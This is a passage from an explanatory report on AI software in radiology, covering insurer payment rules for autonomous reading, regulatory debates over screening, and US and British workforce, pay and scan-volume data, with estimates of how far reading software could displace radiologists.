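| Software alone, if only physician reads earn a fee | $0 | $5 | −$5 |
| Software alone, if it earns the same fee | $40 | $5 | $35 |

If the insurer pays only for a physician's reading, software that works alone loses money even if it never makes a mistake. The hospital still profits from software that makes its radiologists faster, which probably explains some of the appeal of drafting systems and other assisting tools. The law firm Reed Smith notes that payment is often limited to assisting tools.

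The third row of the table covers computer-aided detection. Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram on which they used it, according to Mousa. They received the extra payment whether or not patients benefited.

But a billing code does not guarantee that clinics will use a product. American clinics can bill for an eye test that software reads alone, yet they rarely do. Radiologists could add computer-aided detection to readings they were already doing, whereas a family doctor's clinic has to buy a camera, train staff and find time to take the photographs for the eye test.

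If the insurer paid the same fee for software alone, the hospital in the example would keep $35 a scan and the insurer would save nothing, so the insurer would soon want to cut the fee. A health service with a fixed budget avoids this problem because it keeps whatever it saves on reading. Autonomous reading therefore makes more financial sense in European screening programmes than in American hospitals that charge for each scan.

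### Protection or barrier

The argument that these rules protect patients rests partly on computer-aided detection, which the FDA and Medicare accepted too early. A more recent warning comes from London screening services, where Google's software at first flagged far too many women. No patient was harmed, because the software wasn't making decisions. In *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), the advocacy group Health Action International urged members of the European Parliament to keep medical devices within the AI Act's core high-risk rules. It argues that the safeguards should apply now because hospitals already use AI in diagnosis and treatment, and that copying them into device law would delay them until an uncertain date.

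The opposite argument is that some of these rules keep out a cheaper method however good its results are. The Swedish MASAI trial had good results, but a British service could not copy it outside a study because it gave most mammograms to a single reader. An American clinic could not let software clear even the most obviously normal mammograms. These limits harm patients if a shortage of readers makes them wait longer or miss screening.

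Both positions serve the interests of the people who hold them, since manufacturers want fewer duties and doctors want to keep the work. The American Medical Association, which insists that AI should augment doctors rather than replace them, also maintains the billing codes that American insurers use.

The FDA's requirements are easier to defend than rules that reserve a task for a profession, because a company can meet the FDA's requirements with evidence, as the maker of IDx-DR did. No trial result can satisfy a rule that the reader must be a licensed physician or that two humans must read each image. Such rules do ensure that someone is accountable for each result, but an indemnity from the maker could provide part of that accountability.

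The British rule looks more out of date than the American one because good trials support replacing or removing some second readings, though it is reasonable to wait for EDITH before changing it. The American rule is easier to defend because most American clinics have only one reader, so removing that reader would leave nobody, and no trial has yet followed women whose mammograms were read only by software. Regulators could require such a trial, then allow an exception for clearly normal mammograms, with a maximum miss rate and continuous monitoring. Clinics would still have little reason to use the exception unless Medicare paid for readings without a physician.

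## What has happened to jobs, pay and demand

In 2016 Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists. Since then, hospitals have trained and hired more of them and raised their pay, and many posts are still empty. The past ten years show how fast demand has grown, and so how many scans software would have to take over before hospitals needed fewer radiologists. They don't show what would happen to jobs if software read scans alone, because a doctor still has to read almost every scan.

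### Radiologists in the United States

The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) counts doctors using the American Medical Association's records and lists radiologists under three headings. AAMC (2018) gives the 2017 figures, and *How 1 million active US physicians break down across 52 specialties* (Becker's Physician Leadership) gives the 2024 figures.

| Active doctors | 2017 | 2024 | Change |
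|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology and diagnostic radiology | 27,719 | 28,618 | +3% |
| Neuroradiology (brain and spine) | 3,682 | 5,193 | +41% |
| Interventional radiology | 3,416 | 4,020 | +18% |
| All radiologists | 34,817 | 37,831 | +9% |
| Anaesthesiologists | 41,762 | 43,499 | +4% |
| All doctors | 892,856 | 1,032,365 | +16% |

The number of radiologists rose by 12% between 2010 and 2022, barely faster than the population, according to federal data reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The American College of Radiology reports a 17.3% rise between 2014 and 2023.

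On the AAMC figures, radiology grew only about half as fast as medicine as a whole, but this doesn't seem to be because software was reducing hiring. If hospitals wanted fewer radiologists, pay would stagnate and posts would fill quickly, and the opposite has happened. American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, according to a survey by the medical website Medscape that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. An earlier figure in Works in Progress was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The two figures imply a rise of more than 60% in ten years, or about a fifth after inflation. RadBoard.io, a recruitment platform for radiologists, counted 7,469 job advertisements in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. That is almost one advertisement for every five radiologists, which seems high, and some may be duplicates.

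Slow growth with rising pay suggests that too few radiologists are available. AuntMinnie reports that the number of radiology residency places offered rose by 33% in 15 years, from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025. The number of trainees in all specialties rose by 35% in ten years, according to AAMC's *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026). The American College of Radiology reports that the share of radiologists who stop practising each year also rose, from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, and that most of the rise came before the pandemic. Among about 38,000 radiologists, that increase means over 500 more leavers a year, which is more than the 359 training places added since 2010.

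Hinton's forecast could not have quickly reduced the number of radiologists, because training takes five or six years. A doctor who chose another specialty in 2016 would not have qualified as a radiologist until about 2022.

Radiologists' total workload has grown along with their numbers. Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* describes a study of 46 million examinations at about 170 American sites. Between 2018 and early 2024, examinations rose by about 31% and the number of radiologists by nearly 24%. The average radiologist read 49.1 examinations a day at the start and 49.4 at the end. If software had been saving much time, that average should have risen more. Some time savings are still possible, though, because CT and MRI scans take longer to read than X-rays and have become more common.

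### The British shortage

Britain's figures are unusually complete because every radiology department answers a yearly survey. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* reports the equivalent of 4,513 full-time radiologists in permanent posts, not counting trainees. That is 808 more than five years earlier. Over those five years, the number of consultants (fully trained senior doctors) grew by 3.9% a year, while the number of CT, MRI and other complex scans grew by 5.9% a year.

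The radiologist shortage predates the forecasts of 2016. In England, the number of CT scans rose by 29% between 2012 and 2015, while the number of consultants rose by 5%, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical radiology UK workforce census 2015 report* (2016). Nearly one post in ten was vacant in 2016, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Staffing crisis deepens in U.K., RCR says*, and the share was about the same in 2020, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical radiology census report 2020*.

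The college now emphasises a "shortfall" of 32%, or 2,313 full-time consultants. This is its estimate of how many more consultants hospitals need to provide safe care within contracted hours, not a count of vacancies. The college calls 32% the highest figure since at least 2019, but its report for 2020 gave 33%. It has changed its method since then, so the trend is unclear. The college also campaigns for more posts. Still, hospitals are clearly short of staff, because they spent £362 million in 2025 on outside companies, overtime and temporary doctors to get scans read, more than twice as much as in 2021.

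Hospitals can need radiologists but lack the money to hire them. In 2025, 38% of British departments had a recruitment freeze, up from 19% the year before. One radiologist told the college that they qualified in March 2025 but did not find a job until December, because hospitals had cancelled several posts for lack of money. Tight budgets were the cause, but a student who heard about radiologists without jobs could easily blame AI.

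Students have not been put off radiology so far. About four people applied for each first-year training post in 2013, and about eleven did in 2025.

### Anaesthesiologists and nurse anaesthetists

The number of American anaesthesiologists has grown slowly for years. It was 40,758 in the AAMC's 2014 data book, cited in Becker's ASC Review's *Top 10 specialties with the most active physicians*, and 43,499 in 2024. These figures exclude children's anaesthesiologists, who are counted separately. Their number rose from 2,065 in 2016, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physician specialty preferences are shifting*, to 3,308 in 2024. Including them raises the specialty's recent growth from 4% to about 7%.

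The number of nurse anaesthetists has grown much faster. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, employers had about 40,000 in 2016 and about 48,000 in 2023, a rise of roughly a fifth. Their median pay rose from about $160,000 to about $213,000, somewhat faster than prices.

Nurse anaesthetists do much of the work during the steady middle of an operation, which closed-loop control could take over first, so their jobs would probably be the first to shrink if machines were replacing anyone in the operating theatre. The growth in these jobs doesn't show how closed-loop control would affect staffing, because hardly any hospital uses it outside trials. It does suggest that hospitals have met much of the growing demand for anaesthesia by hiring nurses, so anaesthesiologists' share of the work can fall without any automation.

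In 2017, more than half of anaesthesiologists and more than half of doctors in the main radiology category were 55 or older, compared with 44% of all doctors. Many will have retired by the early 2030s, so both specialties could shrink without anyone losing a job.

### How much reading software would have to take over

The number of specialists a health system needs is:

specialists = scans × minutes per scan ÷ minutes each specialist works

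Here the minutes per scan include a share of everything else radiologists do, such as meetings and teaching. If reading takes a fraction s of the working week, and software removes a fraction r of the reading time, the minutes per scan fall by a fraction s × r. The number of scans must then grow by a fraction 1 ÷ (1 − s × r) − 1 to keep the same number of radiologists busy.

If reading takes half of a radiologist's week and software removes 44% of it, the same share by which screen readings fell in the Swedish trial MASAI, the time needed falls by 22%. The number of scans would then have to increase by 28% to fill the week again.

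The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that British consultants spend 48% of their time reporting scans. At that share, the time needed falls by 21%, and scans must increase by 27% to offset this. The table repeats the calculation with the two North American estimates. It also includes a 28% cut, the reduction one Beijing hospital achieved in the time taken to draft chest CT reports, and a 90% cut, which would require software to report nearly everything alone.

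| Share of week spent reading | Growth in scans needed if software removes 28% of reading | If it removes 44% | If it removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.4% (Vancouver) | 11% | 19% | 49% |
| 48% (Britain) | 16% | 27% | 76% |
| 66.7% (Langlotz's average) | 23% | 42% | 150% |

The last row is probably too high, because Langlotz's average includes time spent performing scans. The 44% column also overstates the likely savings, because MASAI removed second readings and most scans outside breast screening are read only once. If software cut reading time by 44% on a fifth of scans and saved nothing on the rest, a British hospital would need only 4% fewer radiologist hours, and the number of complex scans there grows by more than 4% a year.

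The British figure of 48% includes the 17% of the week that consultants spend reading alongside a trainee. Software may save little of that time, because the consultant still has to teach. If we count only the 31% spent reading without trainees, a 44% cut in that time would require 16% more scans.

The pace of automation matters as much as the final amount. If the number of complex scans keeps growing by 5.9% a year, four years of growth would make up for a 44% cut in the time British radiologists spend reading scans, and ten years would make up for a 90% cut. Software that spread across hospitals over ten or fifteen years might never reduce the number of radiologists, but if hospitals adopted it in two years, they would need many fewer until demand caught up.

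Forecasts of demand vary widely. The American College of Radiology's research institute expects the number of scans to grow by only 17% to 25% by 2055, depending on the type of scan, but examinations at the 170 American sites grew by more than that in about six years. If the institute is right, and radiologists spend the same share of their time reading scans as they do in Britain, 30 years of growth would not make up for a 44% cut in reading work. The institute also expects the number of radiologists to grow by 21%, so after such a cut there would be over a fifth more radiologists than the scans required, ignoring today's shortage. The forecast looks too low, since it implies that scanning will suddenly grow several times more slowly than it has. But if growth did slow that much, the case that AI will displace radiologists would be far stronger.

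Other factors are increasing the need for radiologists. In 2025, 41% of British consultant radiologists worked part-time, up from 33% in 2021, so hospitals need more people to cover the same hours. Consultants also spend about 6.4 hours a week on case conferences, up from about four in 2015. Meetings could easily take up the time saved on reading scans.

### Whether cheaper reading brings more scans

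Jobs would be safer if cheaper reading itself increased the number of scans. The usual evidence is that imaging per insured American rose by 60% in eight years as digital images replaced film. Mousa adds in Works in Progress that visits to doctors did not rise as much, so doctors were ordering more scans per visit. Reports for hospital inpatients took 35 hours instead of 84. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became a common choice.

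Recent American evidence, though, suggests that doctors don't order many fewer scans when reports take longer. Imaging Technology News (2026) describes a study of 2.9 million outpatient scans for Medicare patients, in which the time between scan and reading was 177% longer in 2024 than in 2014. Almost all of the increase came after 2021, yet by early 2024 the number of examinations was growing as fast as before the pandemic. This is weak evidence, because the growth in scans is also one reason the waits got longer.

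Demand for scans can rise for reasons unrelated to the cost of reading them, such as an ageing population and new guidelines that recommend more imaging. Doctors also order scans to save time or protect themselves from lawsuits. In the City University of New York magazine Issue Number One, the health economist Eric Christensen says that an emergency doctor without time for a full examination finds it easier to order a scan.

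The clearest sign that software affects workload comes from AI that speeds up scanning. Among British departments using it, 32% reported more work for their staff, probably because faster scanners produce more images to read, and 16% reported less. Cheaper reading might not add work in the same way. In England, 22% of patients waited more than six weeks for a scan in 2025, so even if reading were free, a hospital could not do many more scans without more scanners and people to run them.

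### Whether the extra scans help patients

Doctors presumably order the most useful scans first, so scans added because reading is cheap tend to be less useful than average. In England, the number of CT scans ordered in emergency departments doubled between 2016–17 and 2023–24, while emergency visits per person stayed about the same. The Royal College of Radiologists thinks many of these scans are unnecessary and sometimes replace an examination or a senior doctor's opinion. Unnecessary scans expose patients to radiation and can delay the right diagnosis.

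Radiology Business' *Radiologists’ inpatient workload increases significantly despite dip in disease severity* reports a similar pattern at one American hospital, where radiologists did far more work for inpatients over a decade even though the patients became less ill. The increase came mostly from doctors ordering CT and MRI in place of X-rays and ultrasound.

In a trial that Sierink and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2016, doctors gave severely injured patients either an immediate whole-body CT or ordinary X-rays with CT only where it seemed necessary. About 16% of each group died in hospital. Faster scanning made immediate whole-body CT possible, but it does not seem to have saved lives overall.

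Other scans are clearly worth having. A CT scan can find a stroke patient's blocked artery so that doctors can remove the clot. The college also cites evidence that, for some cancers, each month's delay in treatment raises the risk of death by about 10%. Extra scans are therefore likely to do more good in England, where patients with suspected cancer may be waiting for one, than in an American hospital that already scans people quickly.

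The college wants hospitals to stop ordering scans that don't help. If hospitals did, scanning would grow more slowly, and radiologists would lose some of the protection that growing demand gives them.

### Why growing employment doesn't rule out displacement

Radiologists still have jobs, but software has not had much chance to displace them. About 30% of American radiologists used AI routinely in 2025, according to Issue Number One. In Britain, 75% of departments use it for something and 58% use it to help interpret images. Of those 58%, nearly three-quarters reported no change in workload, 15% reported more work and 13% less. Andrew Moriarity, who runs a large Michigan practice and describes himself as an AI optimist, says checking the software's output adds work.

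The first certificate for software that clears screening mammograms without a radiologist dates from September 2026, after all of these employment figures, so the figures can't show how jobs change when software reads scans alone.

Shortages could also hide time saved by software. A department with a backlog uses any time it saves to catch up, so its staff stay just as busy. In Britain, hospitals' own staff report only 62% of CT scans within their contracted hours. Outside companies report 28%, and staff on overtime report the other 10%. To do all of this work within contracted hours, staff would have to report 61% more scans in the same time, which means spending 38% less time on each. Software could therefore save more than a third of CT reading time before a hospital needed fewer consultants.

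But with savings on that scale, hospitals would spend less on outside companies and patients would get their reports sooner. Instead, British spending on extra reading rose by 11% in 2025, and American outpatients waited longer in 2024 than in 2023. Software has probably not yet saved much time overall, although growing demand could have offset small savings.

Hospitals may not need to dismiss anyone when displacement comes. In Britain 21% of consultants are due to retire within five years, and the hours needed would fall by the same percentage if software removed 44% of reading. In the European Union about 19% are due to retire in that period, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Automation, not replacement*. Fewer vacancies and training places would therefore be earlier signs of displacement than redundancies.

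Software has been able to do some narrow tasks well for years, yet American hospitals kept competing for radiologists. Ten years of growing demand rule out the timetable predicted in 2016 and the idea that accuracy alone would be enough to replace radiologists. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology jobs to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Such projections rely heavily on past trends, so they would probably miss a sudden change caused by autonomous reading of scans.

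### Who gains from the time saved

Ruthven and Agten expect employers, investors and vendors to take most of the gains, leaving little for employed radiologists. They rely on James Bessen's finding that employment in an automating industry often rises and then falls, as Ward explains. At first, automation makes the product cheaper, and so many new customers buy it that the industry needs more workers. Once most of the demand has been met, further automation only removes jobs. If radiology follows this pattern, employment could fall steeply later despite today's shortage of radiologists.

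Their best evidence is that the share of American radiology practices owned by radiologists fell from 63% to 46% between 2012 and 2024, while private equity's share rose from 1% to 13%. Owners decide how many people to hire, and they keep whatever they save on salaries. High pay gives them more reason to automate. AuntMinnie's *MICI Q3 2026* (2026) surveyed 91 American imaging managers, who were very confident that scan numbers and profits would hold up but worried about the cost of staff.

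The American College of Radiology attributes this change in ownership to falling fees, paperwork, and large practices' advantage in negotiating with insurers. AI did not cause it. The change means many radiologists would be employees when the savings arrived, and would depend on their employers for a share.

Radiologists have been able to demand more pay since 2015 because they are scarce, so the rise in their pay doesn't show that Ruthven and Agten are wrong. Software that saved a lot of time would make radiologists less scarce and weaken their bargaining position.

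The prediction about vendors is less convincing. American regulators authorised 253 AI products for radiology in a single year, according to Issue Number One, and with so many sellers hospitals should be able to bargain prices down. Nor does every vendor sell labour savings, although Cuocolo and Huisman argue that AI pays for itself only by saving labour. Prashant Warier, the founder of Qure.ai, whose software is in more than 2,100 American hospitals, says that its main benefit is earlier diagnosis. Rad AI, which writes the conclusions of reports, does sell labour savings, and its co-founder claims that it saves radiologists almost an hour a shift.

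In Britain most of the saving would go to the public health service, and the companies that read its surplus scans would probably lose out first. The Royal College of Radiologists counts 654 consultants who work mainly for these companies, more than twice as many as five years ago, and estimates that three in ten of the health service's own consultants do extra work for them. If software cleared the backlog, the health service's consultants who do this extra work would keep their hospital jobs but earn less, which is closer to Ruthven and Agten's prediction than to Hinton's.
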